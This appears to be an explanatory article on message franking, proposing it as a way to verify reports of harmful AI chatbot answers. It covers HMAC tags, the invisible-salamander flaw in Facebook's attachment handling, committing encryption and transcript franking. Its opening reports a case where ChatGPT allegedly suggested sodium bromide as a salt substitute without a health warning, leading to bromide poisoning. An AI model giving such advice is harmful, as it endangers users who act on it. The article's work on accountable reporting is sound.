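# Message franking and the verifiable, private reporting of harmful AI chatbot outputs

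## Reporting a harmful chatbot answer and the problem of proof

Message franking is a cryptographic method that lets the recipient of an abusive encrypted message prove what the sender wrote to the company that carried it, even though the company cannot read its users' messages. The company learns nothing about messages that nobody reports. Published franking schemes deal with messages between people, but chatbots raise a similar problem. When someone reports a dangerous answer to the model's developer, the developer has to decide whether the model really produced the reported text.

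*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and after he tried to escape, the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, and the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. For three months he had been replacing table salt with sodium bromide obtained online, after reading in an exchange with ChatGPT that bromide can be substituted for chloride. He recovered during a three-week hospital stay.

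His doctors never saw the exchange. They could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and they wrote that they would "never be able to know with certainty" what it had told him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 the question themselves, the reply included bromide and noted that context matters, but gave no specific health warning. This makes the man's account plausible but doesn't prove it. A chatbot's reply depends on the earlier turns of the conversation and usually on some randomness, so a retry can show that the model is able to produce such an answer, but not that it gave one to him.

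The case report mentions no complaint to OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. If the man had complained by pasting the answer into a form and attaching a screenshot, he would have raised three separate questions: whether the text was authentic, whether it was harmful and whether the developer was at fault. Franking bears only on authenticity. OpenAI's actual response to the case shows how easily these questions are confused. When a reporter asked about it for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition. That reply addressed fault but not what ChatGPT wrote.

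### How a prompt and an answer travel

When a user sends a prompt, the app or browser connects to the service's server over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that protects most web traffic. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes the steps. The user's device and the server agree on which algorithms to use, the device checks the server's certificate to make sure it has reached the right machine, and the two establish a shared secret key that encrypts everything they send afterwards. The server decrypts the prompt, and the model generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many services send the tokens as they are generated, singly or in small batches, so the answer appears gradually. An eavesdropper on the network can observe the size and timing of the encrypted pieces but cannot read them.

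TLS protects messages only while they travel between the user and the server. The server decrypts the prompt, and the user's device decrypts the answer. The user's copy is then ordinary text on a machine the user controls.

A transcript can also become unreliable before the answer reaches the screen. Many chatbots are products that another company, the operator, builds on a developer's model, sending requests through a programming interface. Anthropic describes its interface as stateless. By default, it does not carry the conversation over between requests, so the operator's software sends the whole conversation each time. The interface also accepts "synthetic" turns, which appear under the model's name but did not come from the model. Operators can use these honestly, for example to show the model what format to answer in. But someone could also insert a turn in which the model appears to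 recommend bromide as a salt substitute, ask a follow-up question, and get a genuine reply after the invented one. A transcript can therefore mix turns the model wrote with turns it didn't. An optional beta feature does keep the conversation on Anthropic's side, but Anthropic deletes each thread within an hour of its last use.

### Why a screenshot is weak evidence

Anyone can use their browser's built-in developer tools to change the text displayed on a web page, then take a screenshot. Pasted text is even easier to alter.

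Google met this problem in May 2024, shortly after it had put AI-written summaries at the top of its search results for everyone in the United States. People mocked the results, and Google responded with a post, *AI Overviews*, in which it complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots". Some of them showed dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression, and Google said those answers never appeared. It conceded that other odd answers were real and that forum posts had led to bad advice, such as using glue to get cheese to stick to pizza. People who saw the screenshots had no good way to tell which were real. Google suggested running the search oneself, which is the same test as the doctors' retry. But the company had already made more than a dozen changes to the system by then, so failing to reproduce an answer proved little about whether it had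 ever appeared.

*TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 methods detect forgeries, using 20,000 images full of text, half real and half AI-generated. Most of the images showed screens. The best method, a specialised detector named GAPL, classified 79.3% correctly. The general-purpose models were heavily biased towards labelling images genuine. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, accepted 97.4% of the genuine images but recognised only 37.8% of the fakes.

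GAPL, which had the best of these scores, caught 76.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 17.5% of the genuine images. If 100 of 1,000 reported screenshots were forged (a made-up share for illustration), a detector with those rates would catch about 76 forgeries and wrongly flag screenshots from nearly 160 honest users. The benchmark probably overstates how well detectors would work for this purpose, because its fakes all come from image generators. A screenshot of an edited web page contains no trace of a generator. The browser draws the false answer exactly as it draws a true one, so better detectors of AI images would not help.

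The errors hurt people on both sides of an accusation. In *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, Heaton, Cleary and Navin describe a woman in Florida who spent two days in jail after her ex-boyfriend allegedly fabricated text messages that appeared to come from her. Prosecutors took eight months to drop the charges. They also describe what lawyers have begun to call the deepfake defence, in which someone dismisses a real recording as fake because fakes have become so easy to make. A developer that would rather not hear about a bromide answer can do the same, and as long as screenshots are the only evidence, it can fairly say that any report, even an honest one, could be fake.

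### What the service can look up

How much this matters depends on what the service still has when the report arrives, and there are three situations to distinguish.

In the simplest approach, the service keeps the conversation. OpenAI could check the man's report against the exchange in his account without any cryptography, but outsiders would still have to trust the company about what its log contains. The drawback is that the log also contains everyone else's conversations. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) relays a Washington Post report on the growing number of Americans whose chatbot conversations have become public in court. The Post calls the chatbots "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data", which police and opponents in lawsuits can seek.

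Other services can read the conversation but promise zero data retention, which means the company stores neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request. The server would have held the bromide answer in readable form for a few seconds. When the man was in hospital three months later, the company would have had no copy to compare with his screenshot.

Finally, a service may be unable to read the conversation at all, in which case the company never had the bromide answer. The simplest example is a model that runs entirely on the user's own phone or laptop. It is harder to keep the conversation from the company when the model runs on a server, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*. A messaging server only passes messages along, so it doesn't need to read them, but a server that runs a model has to compute on the text. Green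 judges that methods for computing on encrypted data are practical only for very small models. The remaining option is to run the model inside sealed hardware that the company operating it cannot look into, as Apple did with Private Cloud Compute.

Proof is needed mainly when the service does not keep the conversation or cannot read it. It can also be needed between companies, if the operator of a chatbot has a log and the developer of the underlying model does not.

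### The cryptographic tools

A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same text always gives the same value, but changing "bromide" to "bromine" in a long answer gives a value that bears no resemblance to the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 value, or to recover an unknown text from its value except by guessing the text. Guessing is practical when there are few possibilities. If the hidden text must be either "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches.

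A *commitment* closes that gap. It is a short value that fixes a message without revealing it. One common way to make one is to pick a long random number *r* of fixed length, join it to the message *m*, and hash the two together:

*c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*)

Here *c* is the commitment and *r* is the *opening*, the secret value that, together with the message, lets someone check it. Say Ana wants to show that she can predict football results. On Friday she writes down her predicted winner as the message *m* and sends Ben only *c*. He learns nothing about her prediction, because to test a guess he would also have to guess *r*. Cryptographers call this property *hiding*. On Sunday she sends him *m* and *r*, and he checks that they hash to *c*. She cannot switch teams after the match, because she would need a different message and opening that hash to the same *c*. This property is called *binding*.

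A *message authentication code*, or MAC, is a tag computed from a message and a secret key. Only someone with the key can create or check the tag. A shop could print a code on every receipt, computed from the receipt's text and a key that never leaves the shop. When a customer returns for a refund, the shop recomputes the code from the receipt, and if the customer has altered the price, the two codes will not match. The shop needs to keep only the key, not copies of the receipts. This makes MACs very useful to a service that has promised not to store conversations.

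A technically minded user might save the TLS-encrypted traffic and offer it as evidence in place of a screenshot. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* why this fails. The user's device and the server share the secret key that protects the traffic, and TLS does not sign the data it carries, so a third party cannot tell whether the server sent a given piece of ciphertext or the user made it up. A developer that has kept no record of its own is hardly better able to tell.

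A *digital signature* uses two keys. The signer keeps a private key for making signatures and publishes a public key for checking them. Anyone can therefore check a signature, unlike a MAC. If the shop signed its receipts, the customer, a judge and a rival shop could all verify them without the shop's help. With a signed copy of the bromide answer, the man could prove to the hospital and the newspapers, as well as to OpenAI, that the chatbot gave it. But anyone who stole the copy from his phone could also verify it, and he could no longer deny that the conversation was real.

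### Encryption and sealed hardware

Under *end-to-end encryption*, only the communicating parties can read their messages, not the service that carries them. This guarantee covers delivery and, as Green stresses, does not restrict what the participants do with the text afterwards, so a recipient who shows a message to the platform breaks no encryption. With a chatbot, one of the two ends is the machine that runs the model. If the company can read that machine's memory, it is effectively a party to the conversation, and calling the arrangement end-to-end encrypted does not mean that the conversation is private from the company.

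The sealed hardware is a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents, even with full control of the operating system. *Remote attestation* is signed evidence from the hardware about which software is running inside. Suppose a company publishes the hash of a chatbot program that stores nothing. Before sending a question, the user's phone requests the server's attestation, compares the hash in it with the published one, and stops if they differ. If they match, the phone encrypts the question so that only the program inside the TEE can decrypt it. This is already fast enough to use. Allen and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 7% for a model of 8 billion parameters on Nvidia's hardware, and almost none for larger models.

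The protection is weaker than that of encryption alone. The TEEs now common in servers defend against hostile software, but Allen and colleagues warn that they are not designed to resist an attacker with physical access to the machine. The user also has to trust the manufacturer, which could in principle issue valid attestations for a fake. TEEs can also have flaws. One, known as ÆPIC Leak, let attackers use software alone to extract secrets from running programs and forge attestations. Any proof of a chatbot's answer that relies on attestation has the same weaknesses.

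### The question

A user should be able to prove one answer to the developer without giving the developer the power to read conversations nobody reported. The man who really received the bromide answer needs his report to succeed, while a report of an invented answer should fail, even if the model could plausibly have written it. A service that logs everything can tell the honest user from the forger but gives up privacy, and a service that logs nothing has only screenshots to judge. Message franking addresses this problem for messages between people. The platform computes a MAC over a commitment to a message it cannot read, and keeps only the key.

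## How message franking works

Facebook introduced message franking in 2016 with Secret Conversations, an end-to-end encrypted mode of Messenger. It kept ordinary Messenger chats on its servers in readable form, so it could compare a reported message with its own copy. In a secret conversation, only the participants' devices hold the text. Facebook worried, according to a talk abstract for the University of Oxford's *Seminar series*, that a recipient could forge a report to incriminate the sender and that nobody in between could show it was false. It wanted to be about as confident in reports of encrypted messages as in reports of messages on its own servers.

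The name comes from the post. A post office can frank a letter by stamping the envelope without opening it, and Facebook stamps an encrypted message in a similar way. *Messenger Secret Conversations* (2017), a Facebook white paper whose first version dates from July 2016, describes the protocol. Facebook added franking to the encryption of the Signal Protocol, an open-source design that other messaging apps also use.

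### The two tags

Franking relies on two 256-bit values. The sender's app computes the *franking tag*, and Facebook computes the *reporting tag*. Both use HMAC-SHA256, a standard way to build a MAC from the SHA-256 hash function. HMAC takes a key and a text, hashes them together, and then hashes the result with the key again.

Suppose Ana is writing to Ben. Her app draws a random 256-bit number, the *nonce* NF, and puts it into the message next to the text. It turns the whole structure into a single string, *M*, and computes the franking tag TF:

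TF = HMAC-SHA256(NF, *M*)

TF is a commitment to the message, and NF is the opening. The app encrypts *M*, which contains the nonce, so that only Ben can read it. It then sends the ciphertext and TF to Facebook and destroys any other copies of the nonce.

Facebook can't read the ciphertext, but it knows which account sent it, to whom and when. It joins these facts, called the *context*, to the franking tag and computes the reporting tag RF with a secret key, KF, that only Facebook holds:

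RF = HMAC-SHA256(KF, TF ‖ context)

RF is the stamp. Facebook forwards the ciphertext and both tags to Ben. It needs to keep only KF to check a report later.

Ben's app decrypts *M*, finds NF inside and recomputes the franking tag. If the result differs from the TF that Facebook forwarded, the app discards the message without showing it. If they match, the app displays the message and stores *M*, NF, both tags and the context on Ben's device.

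When Ben reports the message, his app sends Facebook *M*, NF, RF and the context. Facebook computes TF from *M* and NF, and then computes RF from that TF, the context and KF. If the result equals the RF in the report, Facebook knows that it stamped this message. Ben can report only what his device still holds. When a message is set to disappear after a certain time, Facebook's app therefore hides it at that time but deletes it a little later, so that the recipient can still report it.

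The protocol uses HMAC-SHA256 in two ways. RF is an ordinary MAC because its key, KF, stays secret. The franking tag's key, NF, is known to the people who might cheat, since Ana's app chooses it and Ben learns it when he decrypts the message. The tag must therefore be secure even against people who know its key, which is not normally required of a MAC. HMAC-SHA256 meets this requirement because anyone who found two messages with the same franking tag would also have found two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. Some faster MACs lack this property, which later caused problems with photos and videos.

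### One message from start to finish

At 14:05 Ana sends Ben the message "I know where you live". The keys and tags below are made up and have four hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f), while real ones would have 64. Facebook's secret key KF is d240.

| Step | Who does it | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a nonce | Ana's app | random choice | NF = 7c1e |
| Commit to the message | Ana's app | HMAC(7c1e, *M*) | TF = 93ab |
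| Stamp it | Facebook | HMAC(d240, 93ab ‖ Ana, Ben, 14:05) | RF = 5f08 |
| Check before display | Ben's app | HMAC(7c1e, *M*) | 93ab, which matches TF |
| Check the report: commitment | Facebook | HMAC(7c1e, *M*) | 93ab |
| Check the report: stamp | Facebook | HMAC(d240, 93ab ‖ Ana, Ben, 14:05) | 5f08, which matches RF |

Suppose Ben wants to make the threat look worse. He changes the text to "I am outside your house" and reports it with the original nonce, stamp and context. Facebook computes the franking tag of the altered message and gets 21d6 instead of 93ab. It then computes the stamp for 21d6 and gets e77b. The stamp in the report is 5f08, so Facebook rejects the report.

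Ben could try to rescue the forgery in two ways. He could look for a different nonce that gives the altered message the old franking tag, 93ab. Four-digit tags have only 65,536 possible values, so a laptop would find a suitable nonce almost at once. With 256-bit tags he would need around 2^256 attempts, a number with 78 digits. He could also keep the new franking tag and work out the stamp that belongs to it, but that requires KF.

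Lying about the context doesn't work either. If Ben reports the genuine text but names Carl as the sender, Facebook puts Carl's name into the calculation and gets a different stamp. The same happens if he changes the time, or attaches the stamp from one of Ana's other messages to this one. Facebook can detect all of this without a record of the conversation.

### Facebook's three guarantees

Facebook lists three guarantees in the white paper: authenticity, confidentiality and third-party deniability. Each depends on an assumption about the cryptography.

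*Authenticity* means that if Facebook accepts a report, the message came from the sender's device. A forger would have to produce a valid stamp without KF or find a different message with the same franking tag. Facebook therefore assumes that nobody can forge an HMAC-SHA256 value without the key or find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Cryptographers have studied both assumptions for many years, and both are about as safe as any in the field. Authenticity doesn't establish who was using the device, so if someone picks up Ana's unlocked phone and sends Ben a threat, Ben's report will still be authentic.

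*Confidentiality* means that neither Facebook nor any other outsider learns a message's content unless a participant chooses to share it. This assumes that an HMAC-SHA256 value reveals nothing about the message to someone who doesn't know the key. Without the nonce, Facebook could work out short messages by guessing. The guarantee covers only content, so Facebook still sees who writes to whom and when. Secret Conversations also did not end-to-end encrypt delivery and read receipts.

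*Third-party deniability* means that nobody outside Facebook can use cryptography to determine whether a report is genuine. Ben could show a journalist the message, the nonce, the franking tag and the stamp. The journalist could confirm that the franking tag fits the message, but Ben could have invented the message and computed that tag himself. Only the stamp ties the message to Ana, and it looks like a random number to anyone without KF. Facebook assumes that HMAC-SHA256 values are indistinguishable from random ones and that KF never becomes public.

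Facebook also replaces KF periodically, which limits the damage if one key leaks. But the company can then check a report only if it still has the key it used to stamp the message.

### Sender binding and receiver binding

The protocol should also stop Ana from sending Ben a message that he can read but not report. The white paper doesn't list this guarantee, but victims of abuse need it as much as the ones it does list.

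She could try this with a modified app that sends the threat with a false franking tag, say 0000. Facebook can't read the threat, so it can't tell that the tag is false and stamps it like any other. If Ben later reported the message, Facebook would compute 93ab from the text, the stamp would not match, and Facebook would conclude that Ben had forged the message. The check before display prevents this. Ben's app also computes 93ab, compares it with the 0000 it received, and discards the message because the two don't match, so Ben can report any threat that his app shows him.

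Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, in *Fast Message Franking* (2018), credit Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart with the first formal treatment of the subject. In 2017 those three cryptographers defined two properties that a franking scheme needs:

- **Sender binding:** a sender cannot deliver a readable message that the recipient is unable to report.
- **Receiver binding:** a recipient cannot successfully report a message that was never sent.

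The formal definitions describe games that an attacker tries to win. Ver(*N*, *M*, *T*) is 1 if the nonce *N* and the message *M* give the franking tag *T*, and 0 otherwise. To break sender binding, the attacker must produce a ciphertext and a tag *T* such that the recipient's app accepts the ciphertext and obtains *N* and *M* from it, but Ver(*N*, *M*, *T*) = 0. This can't happen in Facebook's protocol for text messages as long as the recipient's app works properly, because the app runs the same test before accepting a ciphertext.

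To break receiver binding, the attacker must find two different messages, *M* and *M*′, and nonces *N* and *N*′ such that

Ver(*N*, *M*, *T*) = Ver(*N*′, *M*′, *T*) = 1

for the same tag *T*. This is a stricter test than the example with Ben requires. Ben had to match a tag that Ana's app had already made, but the attacker in the game may choose both messages, both nonces and the tag. That freedom makes the search much easier. With a 256-bit tag it takes around 2^128 attempts instead of 2^256, which is still far beyond any computer. A scheme that passes this test is also safe when the sender and the recipient work together.

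Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart proved that Facebook's method for text messages has both properties. But Namavari and Ristenpart (2025) note in *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* that Facebook's first design had a flaw in its sender binding. The flaw was in the handling of attachments, which the proof did not cover.

### How a photo could escape a report

Facebook's method for text messages processes each message three times: once to compute the franking tag, once to encrypt, and once to compute another MAC over the ciphertext. This takes no noticeable time for a line of text but takes longer for a long video. Dodis and colleagues report that practitioners did not consider such schemes fast enough for every use.

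Facebook therefore encrypted attachments separately with AES-GCM, one of the fastest standard forms of *authenticated encryption*, which hides the content and adds a tag that lets the recipient detect tampering. Ana's app encrypts the photo with a new key and uploads the encrypted file. Facebook stores the file and returns an identifier. The app then puts the identifier, the key and a SHA-256 hash of the encrypted file in a short message, which it franks and sends like any other. Ben's app uses the identifier to download the file, checks the hash and decrypts the photo with the key.

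The franking tag thus covers directions to the photo instead of the photo itself. That seems sufficient because the hash fixes the encrypted file and the key fixes how to open it, so a single message can lead to only one picture. Dodis and colleagues found that the scheme appeared to prevent a recipient from framing a sender.

The trouble came from the software that assembled reports on Facebook's servers. When Ben reported a conversation, it collected the attachments and removed duplicates, which it recognised by their identifiers. This was unsafe because AES-GCM doesn't ensure that an encrypted file can contain only one picture. Its tag protects against people who don't know the key, but Ana chooses the keys herself. Dodis and colleagues showed that a sender can prepare one encrypted file that opens without error under two different keys, giving an abusive picture under one and a harmless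 one under the other. Cryptographers say that AES-GCM does not *commit* to its key.

If Ana sent Ben both keys in separate messages, he would see both pictures. Facebook's software would verify both messages but treat the pictures as copies of the same attachment, and the abusive one could be missing from the report. A reviewer would then see only the harmless picture and not know what Ben was complaining about. Dodis and colleagues demonstrated this with a photo of a salamander as the "abusive" picture and a photo of a kitten as the harmless one. They called the hidden picture an invisible salamander because Facebook's own name for messages in Secret Conversations was "salamanders".

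Every tag in this attack was valid, and both messages passed the checks in Ben's app and on Facebook's servers. The proof by Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart still held for the text messages it covered. But sender binding failed, because Ben received an abusive picture that he could not include in a report. Proving one component secure gives little assurance about a product whose other parts depend on unproved properties. Here, the other parts depended on each encrypted file decrypting to only one picture.

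Dodis and colleagues told Facebook about the flaw before publishing it. The company helped them understand how its servers handled reports, since that code was not public. It then fixed the problem and paid them a bug bounty. The fix changed only how the servers remove duplicates, so Facebook avoided an expensive update to the app on everyone's devices and the difficulty of making new encryption compatible with older versions. The researchers regarded the fix as ad hoc. The app still encrypted attachments with AES-GCM, so a later change to the app or the servers could expose the same weakness.

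### Encryption that commits to its message

The more thorough repair is to use encryption in which a ciphertext can't decrypt to two different files. Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart had already named the kind that franking needs *compactly committing authenticated encryption*. In it, a short part of the ciphertext also serves as a commitment to the message. The commitment should be short because the platform has to stamp it, and a fixed-length commitment takes no more work to stamp for a two-hour video than for the word "hello".

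Facebook's method for text messages is an example, with TF as the short part. Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart also designed a faster scheme that needs two passes over the message instead of three. AES-GCM needs only one. Dodis and colleagues asked whether a committing scheme could be as fast as AES-GCM, and found that the answer was partly no.

Their argument starts from receiver binding, which means that nobody can find two pairs of key and message with the same tag. The function that computes the tag must therefore be *collision-resistant*, the central property of a cryptographic hash function like SHA-256, so any committing scheme contains a collision-resistant hash function. AES-GCM is fast because it calls AES only once per message block, always with the same key. Earlier research had ruled out security proofs for collision-resistant hash functions that work this way. Dodis and colleagues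 concluded that nobody can prove receiver binding for such a committing scheme either, so provable commitment requires more computation.

They then looked for the least computation such a scheme could require and built one around a new component, *encryptment*, which encrypts a message and commits to it in one operation. SHA-256 processes a text block by block. At each step it mixes the next block into an intermediate value, and the last value becomes the hash. In the new scheme, the sender hashes the message together with a secret key that she uses only once. The intermediate values look random to anyone without that key, so she also uses them to mask the blocks of the message. The masked blocks are the ciphertext, and the final value is the commitment. The recipient, who has the key, runs the same calculation and recovers each block along the way. If the final value differs from the commitment,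 the recipient rejects the message.

A single pass of hashing therefore both encrypts the message and commits to it. A few additional steps turn this into a complete scheme that can protect many messages under one long-term key. A message of *m* 256-bit blocks takes at most *m* + 4 runs of SHA-256's basic step. A one-megabyte photo has 32,768 blocks, so the four extra runs add almost no work. The main drawback is that a step of SHA-256 takes more computation than a step of AES-GCM, though Dodis and colleagues pointed out that some processors already had special instructions for SHA-256, which narrow the gap.

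Researchers have since looked for ways to make existing encryption commit without replacing it. One construction, called CTX, comes from *On Committing Authenticated-Encryption*. It keeps the ordinary ciphertext and replaces only the tag *T* with

*T** = H(*K*, *N*, *A*, *T*)

where H is a hash function, *K* the key, *N* the nonce and *A* any associated data, meaning data that the sender protects against tampering but does not encrypt. The additional work is small because the function hashes the short tag and not the whole message again. A file encrypted this way can no longer open as two different pictures. For franking there is still a catch. In CTX the message follows from the new tag and the rest of the ciphertext together, so the tag alone is not the short commitment that a platform needs to stamp.

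Chan and Karadžić reviewed general-purpose conversions of this kind in *Committing Authenticated Encryption* (2025) and found that every practical one had at least one limitation, such as committing to only some of the inputs or requiring non-standard components. Namavari and Ristenpart nevertheless consider the security of the best current franking protocols well established, at least for reports of single messages.

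### Where franking is in use

Gregoire, Schell and Eskandarian (2026) write in *Third-Party Moderation of Abuse Reports* that WhatsApp and Messenger, both owned by Meta, have deployed message franking. They add that the deployed protocol assumes that the platform carrying the messages is also the moderator that judges the reports.

For Messenger, Meta's own documents support this. The company still lists the Secret Conversations white paper among the technical papers on its *Connect with confidence* page. In 2016 the protocol covered only an optional mode, but in December 2023 Meta began making end-to-end encryption the default for personal chats. Meta's *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (2023) promises that nobody, including Meta, can see a message "unless you choose to report a message to us". Meta's engineers said at the time that they had built the new system on their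 experience with Secret Conversations and WhatsApp, but they did not mention franking. The white paper therefore remains the best guide to how franking works on Messenger, though some details may have changed since 2017.

The evidence for WhatsApp is less direct. In 2021, *On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* described franking as known to be used in Messenger but only "probably" in WhatsApp. Gregoire and colleagues later stated without qualification that WhatsApp uses it, but they are university researchers, not WhatsApp engineers.

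The 2021 post also criticizes franking itself, calling it "secure traceability cloaked in the veneer of abuse reporting". Traceability here means the ability to establish who sent a particular message, which some people fear would undermine private messaging. The criticism is partly right, because once Ben reports a message, Facebook has much better evidence than a screenshot that Ana sent it. But Facebook can't start this process itself, because it has no readable messages to search and can't link a text to a stamp until a recipient hands over the nonce. The stamp also doesn't identify the original author of a forwarded message. If Ben forwards Ana's message to Carl, Ben's app makes a new franking tag and Facebook stamps it with Ben's name.

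Franking may also spread beyond Meta. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on a protocol that would let users of different messaging services message each other. Its draft, *MIMI+MLS Protocol* (2026), includes a franking mechanism that closely follows Facebook's. The sender's app computes an HMAC-SHA256 of the message, using a random value from inside the message as the key. The *hub*, the service that hosts the conversation, then computes a second HMAC-SHA256 over the first one and the context, using its own secret key. When a report arrives, the hub recomputes both HMACs.

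The IETF had to change the design because several companies may handle a message on its way from Ana to Ben, and one of them might be dishonest. In the IETF's version, the encryption protects the franking tag against tampering, so Ana's provider can't swap it for another without Ben's app detecting the change. The hub also digitally signs its stamp and the context, so Ben's app can confirm that no company along the way has altered the stamp, the time or the sender's name. Facebook's protocol has no such signature, so Ben's app can check the franking tag but must store the reporting tag without checking it. If the reporting tag were wrong, Ben would find out only when his report failed.

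The IETF's mechanism is not finished. In *MIMI WG requests CFRG review of MIMI franking mechanism*, Mahy (2025) asked the cryptographers who advise the IETF to examine it, and had to write to them three times between December 2024 and March 2025. The April 2026 draft was still labelled a work in progress and expires on 27 October 2026.

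## Reporting part of a conversation

Single-message franking proves that Ana sent Ben a particular message, but a moderator who sees only that message can still misread it. Namavari and Ristenpart illustrate this with a conversation in which Alice sends two messages and Bob sends one. In invented wording, it might run like this:

- *m*₁, from Alice: "I wore odd shoes to work today"
- *m*₂, from Alice: "My dog died last night"
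- *m*₃, from Bob: "Haha, brilliant"

Bob's message is friendly as a reply about the shoes and cruel as a reply about the dog. Alice can make the friendly reply look cruel by leaving *m*₁ out of her report, even though everything she reports is genuine.

Facebook's stamp includes the time, so a moderator could tell that *m*₃ came after *m*₂. But this is the time the platform handled each message. If Bob's phone had no signal for a minute, he could have sent *m*₃ without having seen *m*₂. The moderator also can't tell from timestamps that a message is missing.

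Cryptographers knew about the problem before Facebook introduced franking. Perrin (2014), in *Message order in group chat (attempt at summary)*, described an "ice cream" attack, in which someone slips a message into a group chat so that a reply about ice cream seems to be about something else. The attack is possible when an app displays messages in a single list even though their order is only partly known. Perrin listed two remedies. The app could show the partial order, or reject one of two nearly simultaneous messages and make its author resend it.

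*A Message Franking Channel* (Huguenin-Dumittan and Leontiadis, 2018) built franking into a two-way channel designed to cope with dropped, replayed and out-of-order messages, but a user could still report only individual messages.

### Four counters

*Transcript franking*, which Namavari and Ristenpart introduced, lets either participant report any selection of messages from a conversation. The platform can then verify their order and detect where the reporter left messages out. All messages pass through its servers, so it can record when each one arrives from the sender and when it reaches the recipient.

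The platform keeps two counters for each person, one for messages sent and one for messages received. A conversation between two people therefore needs four, and Namavari and Ristenpart call their scheme the *quad-counter construction*. It works as follows:

1. Alice's app encrypts a message, computes the franking tag and sends both to the platform.
2. The platform runs an algorithm called TagSend, which adds one to Alice's sending counter. It then computes a MAC over an *acknowledgement* that contains the type of event, the names of both people, the franking tag and Alice's two counters.
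3. The platform delivers the ciphertext to Bob. His app decrypts it, checks the franking tag and tells the platform that the message is valid.
4. The platform runs TagRecv, which adds one to Bob's receiving counter. It computes a MAC over a second acknowledgement, which contains Bob's two counters, and sends it to both people.
5. To report a message, Alice or Bob submits its text, its opening, the franking tag and both acknowledgements. A report can include as many messages as the reporter likes.
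6. The platform runs Judge, which checks the commitments and the MACs. If they are all valid, Judge produces a *causality graph*, a diagram of the sending and receiving events in the report.

In the graph, an arrow leads from the sending of each message to its receipt, and the counters put each person's own events in order. Together they give a *causal order*, which shows which events must have come before others. Some pairs of events have no order. For example, if Alice and Bob write to each other at the same moment, neither message can be a reply to the other, so the graph puts neither first.

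### The example with its counters

The table shows the counters for two versions of the conversation. In each pair, the first number is how many messages that person has sent and the second is how many they have received.

| Event | Whose counters | Bob replies after *m*₂ arrives | Bob replies before *m*₂ arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice sends *m*₁ | Alice's | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Bob receives *m*₁ | Bob's | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
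| Alice sends *m*₂ | Alice's | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Bob receives *m*₂ | Bob's | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Bob sends *m*₃ | Bob's | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Alice receives *m*₃ | Alice's | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

Only Bob's counters differ between the two versions, because Alice sees *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ in that order either way. If Bob sent *m*₃ at (1, 2), both of Alice's messages had reached his phone, whereas only one had if he sent it at (1, 1). The counters don't show whether he had read the messages that had arrived.

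Now suppose Bob replied before *m*₂ arrived, and Alice reports only *m*₂ and *m*₃. She sent *m*₂ at (2, 0), so the moderator knows she had already sent another message. Bob sent *m*₃ at (1, 1) and received *m*₂ at (1, 2), so *m*₃ can't be a reply to *m*₂. The moderator can ask Alice or Bob for the missing message before deciding.

Each event adds one to exactly one of a person's two counters, so if the sending counter rises by *a* and the receiving counter by *b* between two reported events, the report omits *a* + *b* − 1 of that person's events in between. Suppose Alice reports only *m*₁ and *m*₂ from the right-hand column. Bob received them at (0, 1) and (1, 2), so *a* and *b* are both 1 and the report omits one event, Bob's sending of *m*₃. Namavari and Ristenpart give a slightly different test, which would miss this gap because it treats two events as adjacent if the larger of *a* and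 *b* is 1.

An acknowledgement counts only what happened before it was issued. If Bob apologised after *m*₃ and Alice left the apology out, her report wouldn't reveal the omission. The platform could notice that the conversation continued by comparing the report with its current counters, but the published Judge algorithm doesn't do this, so Bob would have to report the apology himself.

### Proving what the reporter wrote

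Earlier franking schemes let people report only messages they had received. This seems reasonable, since a report is supposed to show what the other person did. But Alice wrote *m*₂, and without it nobody can tell that *m*₃ was cruel. (A chatbot user would have the same difficulty, because an answer may make little sense without the prompt.)

The platform's stamp on a sent message doesn't prove that the recipient could read it. Alice could use a modified app to send a franking tag for "Please stop writing to me" with a ciphertext that Bob's app can't decrypt. The platform stamps the tag and Bob's app discards the message. Alice then appears to have proof that Bob ignored her request, though he never saw it. When Alice files her report, the platform could ask Bob to confirm what he received, but if he has been abusing her, he can refuse or stay offline.

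Transcript franking solves this by having Bob's app acknowledge each message when it arrives, before anyone files a report. Alice can then use the acknowledgement to prove that her message reached him in readable form. WhatsApp and Signal already show senders something similar, with one check mark when the server has the message and another when the recipient's device has it.

Waiting for Bob's app to confirm adds a second exchange with the server. To avoid this, the platform can issue the acknowledgement of receipt when it delivers the message, and cancel the acknowledgement if Bob's app reports that the ciphertext is malformed. Waiting also lets Bob misrepresent the order of messages. He could use a modified app to read *m*₂, send his cruel reply and only then confirm *m*₂. The platform's counters would match the right-hand column of the table, and Bob would look innocent to a moderator.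 He can't do this if the platform counts *m*₂ as received on delivery.

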